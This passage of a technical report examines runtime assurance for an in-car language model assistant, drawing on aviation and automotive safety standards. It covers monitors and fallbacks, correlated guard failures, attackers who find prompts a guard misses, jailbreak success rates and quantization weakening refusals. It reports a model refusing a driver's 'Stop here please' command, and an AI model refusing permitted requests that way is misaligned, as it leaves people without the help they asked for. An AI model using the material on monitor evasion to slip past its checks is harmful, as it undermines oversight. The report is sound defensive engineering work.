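A hypothetical drone is meant to fly at up to 120 metres. Its monitor relies on an altitude sensor that works up to 100 metres. One fallback, a parachute, needs at least 30 metres to open, and the other, an automatic landing, works only below 20 metres. The drone's coverage is therefore 0 to 20 metres and 30 to 100 metres. ASTM's formula allows separate ranges like these, but the drone can't climb from one to the other without crossing the gap. Nagarajan and colleagues say designers can either develop another monitor or fallback for a gap or forbid operation there. Forbidding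 operation between 20 and 30 metres would keep this drone below 20 metres, so its designers need a parachute that can open from 20 metres.

For the car assistant, the list must include the kind of mistake as well as the task, because a monitor that catches a temperature of 230 degrees can't detect a wrong town.

| What could go wrong | Monitor | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A temperature outside 16 to 28 degrees | Permission table | Leave the temperature alone | Covered |
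| Heating left on after the driver gets out | None | Turn the heating off | Gap, which a check for an empty seat would close |
| A route beyond the car's range | Map and battery check | Keep the old route | Covered |
| A route to the wrong Newport | None | Keep the old route | Gap, unless the driver confirms the county with a button |
| A message sent without approval | State machine | Keep the draft unsent | Covered, if approval comes from a button |
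| A dangerous answer about medicine | Learned guard only | Fixed line | Removed |
| Another harmful answer in free text | Learned guard only | Fixed line | Removed, if the harm affects safety |

The procedure is useful even to a company that doesn't certify anything. If the company started its list of operating points with the car's situations, including "parked, heating on, nobody in front", it would see the danger to the dog before anyone wrote a rule.

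Designers can easily remove a tool by deleting its command from the permission table, but removing a topic is much harder. A drone can measure whether it is above 100 metres, but the car needs a learned classifier to recognise a medical question, and engineers can't assure that classifier in advance. When the classifier misses a medical question, the system operates outside its coverage undetected. If applied strictly, the procedure would leave an assistant that turns speech into commands and plays recorded lines, but can't hold a conversation.

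### Thresholds, bounds and the time between them

In F3269, the predefined bound is the edge of the safe state, and runtime assurance has failed if the system crosses it. The trigger threshold lies inside the bound, as in Simplex, and crossing it only makes the monitor switch to the fallback. The system may then come back inside the threshold and return control to the main function, stay safely between the two limits under the fallback, or go on to cross the bound.

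ASTM's main example is automatic ground collision avoidance, in which the unassured function is the pilot. Pilots are licensed, but they can become disoriented or pass out. The system takes control when a crash is imminent, performs a recovery manoeuvre, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is flying clear of the terrain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fighter dives at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, so it loses 100 metres of height every second. A pull-up at five times the force of gravity takes about another 140 metres. If the bound is 50 metres above the ground and the system takes half a second to sense, decide and act, the threshold must be 240 metres. If it takes two seconds, the threshold rises to 390 metres.

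Section 5.4.3.8 of the standard lists the events in order: the start, leaving the normal region, and then either returning or failing. These can all happen in a single time step, according to the section, so a system that checks too rarely might cross both limits between two checks. Designers should therefore estimate, while the system is still in the normal region, when it could leave or fail, and set their margins accordingly. Under a separate, binding requirement, they must quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, including the time to select and start the fallback. Appendix X5 gives a non-mandatory example of how to implement this.

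The same calculation applies to the closing line that the car keeps ready. While the loudspeaker plays a ten-token sentence for three seconds, the main model needs 0.5 seconds to write the next one and the monitor needs 0.8 seconds to check it. If starting the recording takes 0.1 seconds, the total is 1.4 seconds, or about 2.4 on a chip that heat has slowed by a factor of 1.7, and both fit within the three seconds. But the recovery ends only when the closing line has finished, so if a phone call cuts off "please ask a pharmacist first", the recovery has failed even though the switch was on time.

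No equivalent calculation exists for the guard's own trigger threshold, because a score of 0.5 doesn't show how close the system is to causing harm the way a height of 240 metres shows how far an aircraft is from the ground.

### Nine lives and an aircraft that was already acceptable

Ground collision avoidance has the best record of any system of this kind. According to Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, research ran from the mid-1980s to 2011. The US Air Force installed the system in its F-16s in 2014 and 2015, and it reached the F-35 in late 2019. By about 2020 it had saved nine lives. Hook and Skoog don't report how often it intervened needlessly or too late, so their paper isn't enough to judge how reliable it is.

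These aircraft had also flown for years without the system. It made an already acceptable aircraft safer, and would have been well worth having even if it had missed one crash in ten. A monitor that is supposed to make an unacceptable component acceptable must be much more reliable, because nothing else stops the failures it misses. Makers of phone assistants tend to use guards in the first way, as an extra layer on a model with safety training. They shouldn't then cite the guard as the reason the model can safely give medical advice.

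Hook and Skoog later built a drone system with separate monitors for terrain, other aircraft and airspace boundaries, and their work led to the ASTM standard. They prefer several simple monitors to one that covers everything because simple ones are easier to verify. When monitors disagree, the system acts on the one guarding against the most serious consequence, so it protects human life first, then the aircraft, then the mission. The car's brake warning takes priority over its other fallbacks for the same reason.

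### A camera that learned only in the morning

Cofer's slides describe a demonstration by Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, that is closer to the language model case because the unassured part is a neural network. The network uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a runway or taxiway, and the aircraft steers by that estimate. The aircraft must stay on the paved surface and should avoid stopping on the runway unnecessarily.

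Three conventional monitors estimate the same distance in different ways. The first adds up speed readings from GPS, the second finds the painted line with ordinary edge detection, and the third adds up accelerations from the inertial sensors. Verified software selects the most trustworthy estimate at each moment and predicts where the aircraft would stop if it braked. It then commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Going slowly shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, so it avoids many full stops. Collins generated the selection software and a proof of its correctness from a formal specification.

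To provoke failures, the engineers trained the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, then trained it only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. Cofer doesn't report how many runs or failures there were, so the tests demonstrate the design but provide little evidence about its failure rate.

A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. The system uses it only to help decide when to resume normal operation after slowing or stopping. This is a sensible use of a learned or statistical monitor, provided that the conventional monitors can still prevent the system from resuming.

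Cofer also questions whether engineers can always build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because GPS measures the same distance by an independent method. The car assistant has independent measurements of its battery and cabin temperature, but it has no such measurement of whether an answer about antihistamines is right, and a second language model's judgment would not provide one.

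### Where the rules stand

No finished standard yet covers the development of learned components for aircraft. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing one together, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (August 2025) gave June 2026 as the target date. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

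The draft covers models that developers train in advance on labelled examples and that don't change in use. It applies only up to level C and leaves out information security. A small network that reads a seat's pressure sensors would fit, but a guard model probably wouldn't. The draft includes processes for managing the quality of the training data, and developers usually build a guard model from a language model that somebody else trained on a vast amount of unlabelled text.

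Bezzecchi and colleagues report that both main authorities have reservations about the draft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worries about the schedule. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished model. The FAA wants evidence such as the expected error, the statistical confidence in it and the effect of small input changes. A guard's measured miss rate is at least evidence of this kind.

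EASA's first proposal, from November 2025, sets general rules for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A second proposal will apply the rules to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on the first proposal closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B, and that a component doesn't qualify for a lower level just because it is a small part of a larger system. A designer therefore can't assume that putting a monitor around a network will reduce what EASA requires of the network.

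These plans barely cover language models. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* states that the proposal leaves generative AI to a later extension. In June, EASA (2026) published a non-binding draft concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation. mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that the draft also allows ready-made language models, with strict limits on how critical their function may be.

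In a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still lists language models among emerging technologies to discuss. It also accepts that an AI tool may need no qualification if its output is fully and independently verified. Runtime assurance uses the same reasoning, but EASA applies it there to tools that aviation organisations use, such as data analysis software, not to equipment that flies.

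The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe a Collins project in which a small neural network recommends cruising altitudes, replacing a calculation that needs more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is only level D, the lowest level that requires any evidence. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would be enough, including a description of the conditions the network is meant for, its training data and its test results. The project is a precedent for a learned component on limited hardware, but only at level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report no FAA position on language models.

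It is unclear whether any authority has accepted F3269 as a means of compliance, an officially recognised way to show that a design meets the rules. ASTM wrote in 2021 that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions, and that it anticipated its standard would help. An FAA specialist helped to draft the standard and contributed an example, but this does not mean that the FAA has accepted it. When the FAA accepts a standard, it can publish a notice, as it did on 18 November 2026 for ASTM's F3264-25, which covers 65 sections of the FAA's rules for small aeroplanes. *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* (Ryan, 2026) does not mention F3269 in connection with that notice. An authority could also agree to the use of F3269 in a single project without announcing it generally.

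### Several percent of misses

The learned monitors that fit on a phone fall far short of aircraft standards. Suppose the car's main model drafts one dangerous answer in 1,000, the guard misses 5% of them, and a driver asks 20 questions an hour. The car would then speak a dangerous answer once every 1,000 hours. If a million cars were each driven for an hour a day, that would be 1,000 dangerous answers a day. Guidance for airliners allows a major failure, the category that corresponds to software level C, about once in 100,000 hours. Lowering the guard's miss rate to 0.05% would meet that limit, but the guard would still lack the evidence that DO-178C requires, because nobody could trace its behaviour to a requirement.

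Aircraft certification sets the level of assurance by the worst consequence of a failure, and a function that can't affect safety needs none. There is a good argument for putting an app that summarises emails in that category. Most wrong answers from an open-ended assistant also waste only a little time, and many drivers would ignore a dangerous one, but the argument is weaker here because users can ask about antihistamines as well as medieval history, and how critical the function is depends on what they ask.

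Designers can assess each function separately, so that the climate command has a verified monitor even if the performance of the monitor for casual conversation has only been measured. F3269 allows several runtime assurance systems side by side as long as they don't compete to control the same output. Speech and tools meet that condition because one drives the loudspeaker and the other sends commands. But if the tool monitor blocks a message while the speech monitor passes "I've told Maya you'll be late", the driver believes something false even though both outputs are within their own limits. The speech monitor therefore needs the same record of completed actions that the fallback uses.

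## What car safety standards ask of a monitor and a fallback

Aircraft engineers set a function's assurance level by the worst harm its failure could cause. Car engineers also consider how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could still prevent the harm, so the same mistake by the car assistant can require a much stricter monitor in one car than in another.

### From a mistake to a level

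ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, covers harm caused by malfunctions. Engineers list the ways a function could fail, consider each failure in different driving situations, and rate the result for severity, exposure and controllability. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), exposure from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Exposure is how often the car is in the driving situation, not how often the function fails. Controllability is how well the driver, not the car's electronics, can control the situation.

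A grid, reproduced in full in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*, turns the three ratings into a level from A to D. Adding the ratings gives the same result. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Anything lower gives QM, for "quality management", meaning the manufacturer's ordinary quality process is enough. If any rating is zero, the event falls outside the standard. D is the strictest level, whereas in aviation it is A.

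A wrong answer to a driver's question about which planet has the most moons hurts nobody. But if the main model changes the destination without being asked just before a motorway exit, the navigation voice could tell the driver to leave the motorway immediately, and she could swerve across a lane.

| What goes wrong | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a trivia question | S0 | Any | Any | None |
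| A sudden route change near an exit, with the driver steering | S3 | E3 | C1, because nearly all drivers would ignore the instruction | A |
| The same change in a car that steers itself while nobody watches the road | S3 | E3 | C3 | C |

These ratings are judgements. Another team might choose C2 for the driver because the instruction comes so late, which would give level B. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) gives example results only for collision hazards of systems that control the car's motion, so it is little help with a voice assistant. Severity counts only injuries to people, so heating left on in a parked car could get a level because of the danger to a child, but not because of the danger to a dog.

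The designers could deal with the swerve by adding a rule that no route change takes effect within 500 metres of a junction. Software can check this from the car's position and the offline map.

A route change can pass that rule and still be bad. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty commands that made it skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run short of fuel. Monitors that checked only for driving dangers such as collisions detected none of these faults in 108 runs each. A monitor that compared the car's current progress with its mission detected 41% of them, but the car completed only 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor, because the warnings often came too late. Predicting where each command would lead raised the completion rate to 73% and took only 0.08 milliseconds per step.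 The car assistant's range rule is similar because it checks the whole route before the car follows it.

### Splitting a requirement

Developing a part to a high safety level is expensive, so ISO 26262 lets engineers split a demanding requirement between two parts, each of which may then meet a lower level. This method is called decomposition, and Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) lists the permitted splits.

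| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to 4 for D, each pair adds up to the original level.

The two parts must be sufficiently independent, and each must meet the original requirement by itself. Otherwise both keep the original level. Two copies of the same software generally aren't independent enough, for the same reason that Sha and colleagues distrusted majority votes among identical programs. When one part performs the intended function and the other is a safety mechanism, such as a monitor, ISO recommends giving the safety mechanism the higher of the two levels. A split generally can't lower the switch's level. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the current edition, keeps decomposition in the same clause.

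For a language model, only the splits that put the model at QM are realistic, because levels A to D all require engineers to trace the software's behaviour to written requirements. The monitor then has to meet the full original level, much as it does under ASTM's aircraft standard. Decomposition lets the manufacturer use the model, but it doesn't make the monitor any easier to develop. In the motorway example, the monitor that enforces the 500-metre rule must meet level A, while the main model can stay at QM.

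### A monitor that depends on what it checks

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) makes a bolder claim for decomposition. Its framework, FAME, turns a written safety rule into a small monitor program. Yang and Wang tested it in a driving simulator on a neural network that detects pedestrians. The rule required anything the network classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead to keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. The monitor needed less than 1 MB of memory and under 0.1% of the network's processor time, so it would fit easily on a small device.

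The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. In one of those 29, low sun hid a pedestrian from the network for 12 frames, and the monitor detected that someone it had been tracking had vanished without leaving the area. It missed the other two, in which the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The samples are small, so the true error rates could be higher. Yang and Wang calculate a false alarm rate of up to 3.6%, and the same method gives a miss rate of up to 21%.

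They argue that, for example, a network responsible for a level D function could be paired with a monitor verified only to level B and a verified way to reach a safe state. The permitted splits don't allow this, because a level B monitor needs a level B partner, and a network that can reach only QM needs a level D monitor.

FAME's monitor also fails the independence condition, because it relies on the network's own labels and confidence scores. When the network labels a pedestrian as a statue with high confidence, the monitor has no other evidence that anyone is there, so one error makes both fail, which is a common-cause failure. Yang and Wang treat the two misses as a gap in the rules and propose another rule, that the network must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. But checking that rule on the road requires already knowing who is a pedestrian. A radar that detects people independently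 of the network would come much closer to meeting the standard.

FAME can still catch an unsteady detector with little computation, but it doesn't justify a lower level for the monitor. For the same reason, a decomposition can't rely on a probe, which reads the main model's activations. The 500-metre rule does better because its monitor gets the car's position and the map from the navigation system.

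### Sharing one chip

Parts with different levels may run on the same chip if the less trusted part can't disturb the more trusted one. ISO 26262 calls this freedom from interference, which means that a failure in one part can't spread to the other. Independence is a stronger condition because it also requires that no single cause can make both fail. *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, from exida, acknowledges that the terms can be confusing.

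The main model could disturb the monitor through memory, processor time or data.

| Shared resource | What could happen | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A bug in the model's software overwrites the limit of 28 degrees with 280 | Hardware that stops the model from writing to the monitor's memory |
| Processor time | A long prompt keeps every core busy, and the monitor runs late | A core or regular time slots reserved for the monitor, and a watchdog timer |
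| Data | The model changes a command after the monitor has checked it | The monitor checks and forwards its own numbered copy |

Memory protection is harder to get right on a chip built for AI. The main model often runs on an accelerator that reads and writes memory without going through the main processor. Protection inside the main processor doesn't restrict those reads and writes, so the chip needs a second protection unit between the accelerator and the memory.

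A reserved core isn't enough either if the monitor has to share memory bandwidth with the model. Designers can avoid this by keeping the monitor's code and data in a small memory beside its core. The permission table fits there because it takes up less than 1 KB, but a learned guard of 0.3 GB is too large and still has to share the bandwidth.

Even with perfect isolation, parts of one chip can fail together because of heat, a power fault or a bad clock signal. Where the split depends on independence, the safest arrangement is to put the rule monitor and the switch on a separate microcontroller, a small, simple computer that cars already contain in large numbers. The learned guard would stay with the main model as an extra layer, and the safety argument wouldn't rely on it.

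### How engine makers watch the throttle

Car makers faced a similar problem when they replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine with software, because a bug could now make a car accelerate by itself. German manufacturers agreed on a common solution, the E-Gas concept, which has three levels of software and hardware. These are called layers here to avoid confusion with levels A to D, which are unrelated.

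The first layer is the full engine control program, which handles fuel, ignition, emissions and comfort. The second layer runs a much simpler calculation of how much torque the driver could be asking for, and compares it with an estimate of what the engine is producing. The third layer checks that the computer itself still works. A separate chip keeps sending the computer test questions and checks that the right answers come back on time.

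Suppose the driver presses the pedal lightly and the second layer allows 80 newton metres plus a margin of 20 (these numbers are invented). If the engine produces 150 newton metres for longer than a fixed time, the second layer limits the engine. If the computer is too damaged to do this, the separate chip cuts power to the throttle motor, and a spring moves the throttle to a small opening that lets the driver pull over slowly.

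The second layer closely resembles a Simplex monitor, but its fallback takes power away instead of handing over to another full controller. The third layer checks that the monitor still gives correct results. A watchdog timer detects a monitor that has stopped responding, but not one that returns "allow" for every command. In the car assistant, a separate chip could test the permission table once a second with a command to set the cabin temperature to 230 degrees. If the table ever allowed the command, the chip would cut off the main model's access to the tools. The switch would have to recognise these test commands and never carry them out.

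### Harm without a malfunction

If the assistant tells the driver that a second antihistamine is fine, every chip and program may be working as designed. ISO 26262 doesn't cover this case. A separate standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers harm that occurs without a fault, either because a function isn't good enough for the situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger the harm, such as low sun in front of a camera. They then change the design or restrict its use, and test to find dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet.

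For the assistant, one trigger would be a question whose answer changes because the person is driving. ISO wrote the standard mainly for driver assistance and automated driving, so applying it to medical advice means using its method outside its main scope. It still fits better than ISO 26262, and this is unlikely to change soon. A 12-week ballot on drafts for a third edition of ISO 26262 opened on 14 October 2026, and the draft of Part 8 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026) still excludes how well a system performs when nothing is broken. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL Solutions expected the new edition in 2027, with updates for AI.

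ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is specifically about AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Manufacturers who follow it manage the risks of AI components throughout their life, including how the components respond to unfamiliar inputs. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examines what the specification offers for language models. ISO/PAS 8800 recommends measures including adversarial and robustness testing and stating the intended values, but has only a few short sections on whether a model's behaviour matches what people intend. For a language model, stating the values usually means writing instructions in its prompt, and the main model may not follow them.

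Car makers also have little control over a model that another company trained for general use. Feakins and colleagues, one of whom works for Jaguar Land Rover, conclude that this makes measures around the model, such as runtime monitoring, more important.

### A safety argument with missing pieces

Feakins and colleagues wrote a safety argument for a language model that helps control a car. The argument is a tree in which each claim must rest on smaller claims or evidence. It focuses on the danger that steering is delayed because the model either doesn't do what the driver intends or responds too slowly. They left several branches unfinished. One of these, the claim that a safety monitor would catch unsuitable behaviour, was unfinished because it was unclear how the monitor would work.

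They then tested Talk2Drive, an openly available system for controlling a vehicle by voice. It turns speech into text, has a language model choose a command, and runs the matching script. For each of four models, they spoke 30 commands into a laptop, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking. The distances below assume a speed of 30 metres per second (108 km/h).

| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance travelled in the average delay |
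|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 55 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 93 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 110 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Over 17.5 s | 105 s | Over 525 m |

Speech recognition alone took between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds on average, although all four models are now old and a local model would avoid the network delay. The fictional car's main model takes another 0.75 seconds to write a 15-token command, so the car would travel about 60 metres before it could react. That delay hardly matters when setting a new destination, but it is far too long for avoiding an obstacle.

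The models' choices matched those of a simple keyword rule on 57 to 70% of commands, but this doesn't measure accuracy because the rule could be wrong too. For "Please speed up", the rule and all four models chose a change to the left lane. The commands that went ahead on bad transcripts were more worrying. When the driver said "Slow down and move to the right lane", the recogniser gave Claude Opus 4.5 an empty transcript, and the model chose a change to the *left* lane. A monitor could easily block every command with an empty transcript.

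When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it couldn't help with that request, a refusal that leaves the car moving. Feakins and colleagues note that 30 commands can show that such failures exist but not how common they are. Even one failure shows that a fallback designed for conversation can be dangerous when the model controls a vehicle. The simplest remedy is to keep the language model out of braking and steering and let a dedicated control handle an urgent stop.

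### A fallback that regulators have defined

In automated driving, the recognised safe state for when the system can't continue is called the minimal risk condition. According to *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, the January version of the definition described a state in which the likelihood of a collision is as low as possible, while the June version requires a "stable, stopped condition". The June definition is easier for a computer to check, because detecting whether the wheels are turning is easier than establishing that no other state would be safer.

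Negotiators of new United Nations rules have been moving to the term "mitigated risk condition", according to a May 2026 proposal listed in *ADS* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. Under text proposed during the negotiations, which the site also summarises, the car would come to a full stop with the parking brake on. It might stop in its lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and what the system can do. These places are not equally safe, so a system that can reach the shoulder has a better fallback than one that can only stop in its lane.

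The UN rules aren't in force yet. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum on vehicle rules adopted them on 24 June. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still lists the text as a draft, provisionally numbered 185. It becomes a regulation unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

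Under the new rules, manufacturers must show that an automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk. They also need an audited safety management system, credible test environments and continuous monitoring of cars on the road (UN News, 2026). These rules don't apply to an assistant that only answers questions and sets the cabin temperature, but they would matter if the assistant could give commands to a self-driving car.

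No regulator has defined a safe state for speech, so the designers of an assistant have to define one for each function, and they should do so before choosing a model. If the safe state after a failed route change is "keep the old route", almost any model will do, because ordinary software can restore the route without it. If the safe state is "stopped at the roadside", the time and distance needed to get there limit how long the monitor and the fallback can take, and the designers may find that no language model should be used in that part of the car.

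## Testing the whole system on the device

After designers have chosen a safe state, a monitor and a fallback for each function, they still have to test the complete assistant on the hardware that people will own. Tests of single parts don't reveal faults in how the parts work together. For example, a guard that catches 95% of unsafe drafts is no use if a bug lets the loudspeaker start before the guard has finished checking the draft.

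### What each stage adds

In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) tested a complete system built around a main model with 4 billion parameters. An input check first rejects requests that look harmful. The system then classifies the request and looks for reference material that could support an answer. After the main model writes its answer, an output check either releases it or replaces it with a safe alternative.

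On 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, the system blocked 88.0% of the harmful ones and allowed 89.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 69.0% and 98.5% for the main model alone. The extra stages blocked 38 more harmful prompts, but also 18 more harmless ones.

Zhou and colleagues then cut the connection that let the input check stop a request. The check still examined every request and recorded its decision. The share of harmful requests that the system intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54.0%. Both versions ran without two parts of the output check, so the first figure differs from the 88.0% above. The input check worked as well as before, so testing it alone would not have revealed the fault. A software update in a car could cause the same fault by removing the code that acts on a rejection but keeping the code that logs it.

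They also removed whole stages and sent the system 400 harmful prompts.

| Stages in use | Prompts that got an unsafe answer | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 (0.25%) | 297 ms |
| All except the output check | 1 (0.25%) | 286 ms |
| All except the input check | 27 (6.75%) | 4,008 ms |
| All except both checks | 66 (16.5%) | 2,436 ms |
| Main model only | 63 (15.75%) | 2,465 ms |

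The output check reduced unsafe answers from 66 to 27 when the input check was missing, although it seems to add nothing in the first two rows. How much a stage contributes depends on what the other stages have already stopped, so the stages' separate scores can't be added up.

The full system was also eight times as fast as the main model alone, because the input check stopped most requests before the main model wrote anything. That advantage would disappear in ordinary use, because most drivers' questions are harmless and would go through every stage. During the output check, the main model writes several more versions of the answer, because disagreement between versions suggests it is making things up. In a separate test of this check, Zhou and colleagues used five versions. If the model in the fictional car wrote five extra 60-token answers one after another, the driver would wait 15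 seconds longer.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of stages. Zhou and colleagues assembled a harder set of 600 scenarios from existing benchmarks and their own additions. On this set, the full system mishandled 45 of 240 harmful or adversarial requests (19%), compared with 0.25% in the table.

### When the model and the monitor fail together

Multiplying the failure rates of the parts gives the whole system's failure rate only if the parts fail independently. Suppose drivers ask 1,000 risky questions. The main model would give an unsafe answer to 50 of them (5%), and the monitor would miss an unsafe answer to 100 of them (10%). If the errors are independent, about five questions fall into both groups, so 0.5% of the questions get an unsafe answer. But if both tend to fail on the same questions, all 50 could be among the 100. The monitor would then catch none of the unsafe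 answers, and 5% of the questions would get one, even though the monitor's miss rate is still 10%.

For cases in between, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula. If two parts fail at rates *p* and *q*, both fail on the same input at the rate

*pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. With rates of 5% and 10%, a correlation of only 0.3 raises the joint rate from 0.5% to 2.5%. At 0.69, the highest value possible with these rates, it reaches 5%.

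A common-cause failure can produce such a correlation. For example, the main model and the guard may both have learned from web pages that discuss antihistamine doses without mentioning driving. Reliability engineers use a "beta factor" for the share of one part's failures whose cause also makes the other fail. If the beta factor here is a fifth, 10 of the 50 unsafe answers get through because of the shared cause and about 4 of the other 40 get through by chance, for a total of about 14, or 1.4%.

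Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how much such errors overlap, using 560 actions that a software agent should not be allowed to take. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% got past both models, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4%, more than either model, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the models, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

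This is good evidence for pairing a learned guard with rules instead of a second learned guard. Judges from different companies overlapped about as much as judges from the same one. But the 1.3% comes from only seven actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 2.6%. The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in an area they weren't written for, which makes them a poor monitor there, however independent they are of the learned guard.

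Yang also added rules for cloud services, which lowered the miss rate of the rules alone from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting any action sent to a person for review as a miss. The combined system did not improve, because the models already caught everything the new rules caught. Changing how reviews are counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions. In a car where nobody is available to review actions, a verdict of "ask a person" should count as a miss unless it triggers the fallback.

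These measurements compare judges with each other, but the car maker needs to know how the guard's errors overlap with the main model's. This overlap is of some concern because *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which different models' errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. The best way to account for it is to measure the guard's miss rate on unsafe drafts the car's own main model wrote, because that rate already includes the overlap.

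False alarms don't combine predictably either. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured seven safeguards one at a time and calculated that together they would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but the assembled system refused 83%. Such estimates can fail partly because some safeguards change the prompt, so the next one receives different text than it did when tested alone.

### How many trials a claim needs

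If a system has a miss rate of *p*, the probability of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if a test finds no misses in *n* trials, designers can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing with this confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials if there are no misses, and about 4,700 if there is one.

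Each trial used to measure a miss rate needs an unsafe draft. If the main model writes one for 5% of risky prompts, designers need 60,000 prompts to get 3,000 unsafe drafts. The fictional car takes 3.8 seconds to write and check a 60-token answer, so one car would need about 63 hours, even if heat never slowed its chip. Designers can collect the drafts on a server and use the device only to check them, but they still need a smaller test of the whole sequence on the device.

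One of 400 attacks succeeded against Zhou and colleagues' full system, a rate of 0.25%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.006% to 1.4%, so the true rate on prompts of that kind could be over five times the measured one. The version without the output check has the same interval. Because both intervals are so wide, the test can't rule out that the output check makes a real difference even when the input check is working.

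All of this assumes that the trials are independent and that future requests resemble the test. Three thousand rewordings of 30 questions are much weaker evidence than 3,000 different questions. Neither assumption holds for attackers, who look for prompts that the monitor misses. Once an attacker finds one, it may work every time and anyone can copy it, so a monitor that misses 0.1% of the test prompts may miss all of the attacks that people actually use.

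Alotaibi and Ahmed found a large difference even between two automated attacks. The first got past an 8-billion-parameter guard model 3% of the time. The second succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the computation. Designers can report how a system did against a particular attack with a particular amount of computation, but they can't infer a failure rate for attackers in general from those results, however many trials they run.

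Real users' prompts can also differ from those used in testing. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports on detectors that read a model's activations, with thresholds meant to stop 5% of harmless prompts. The detectors stopped roughly 12 to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, or 2.3 to 5.4 times the intended rate. The researchers had set the thresholds using 200 prompts from a curated collection, which scored lower than real users' prompts.

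### The copy that ships

Developers often evaluate a model at full precision, while the device runs a quantized copy. Checking that the copy still writes well isn't enough to show that it is still safe. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The worst case was a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, a plausible size for a phone.

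The number of bits doesn't predict the damage. Seven of Kadadekar's nine cases came from two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, but another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed refusal rates by less than 3 points in every model. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) found shifts in opposite directions. At 4 bits, one 3-billion-parameter model complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, but also refused more harmless requests. Another model of the same size became more likely to continue a harmful answer when given its first few words. A third model showed no clear change.

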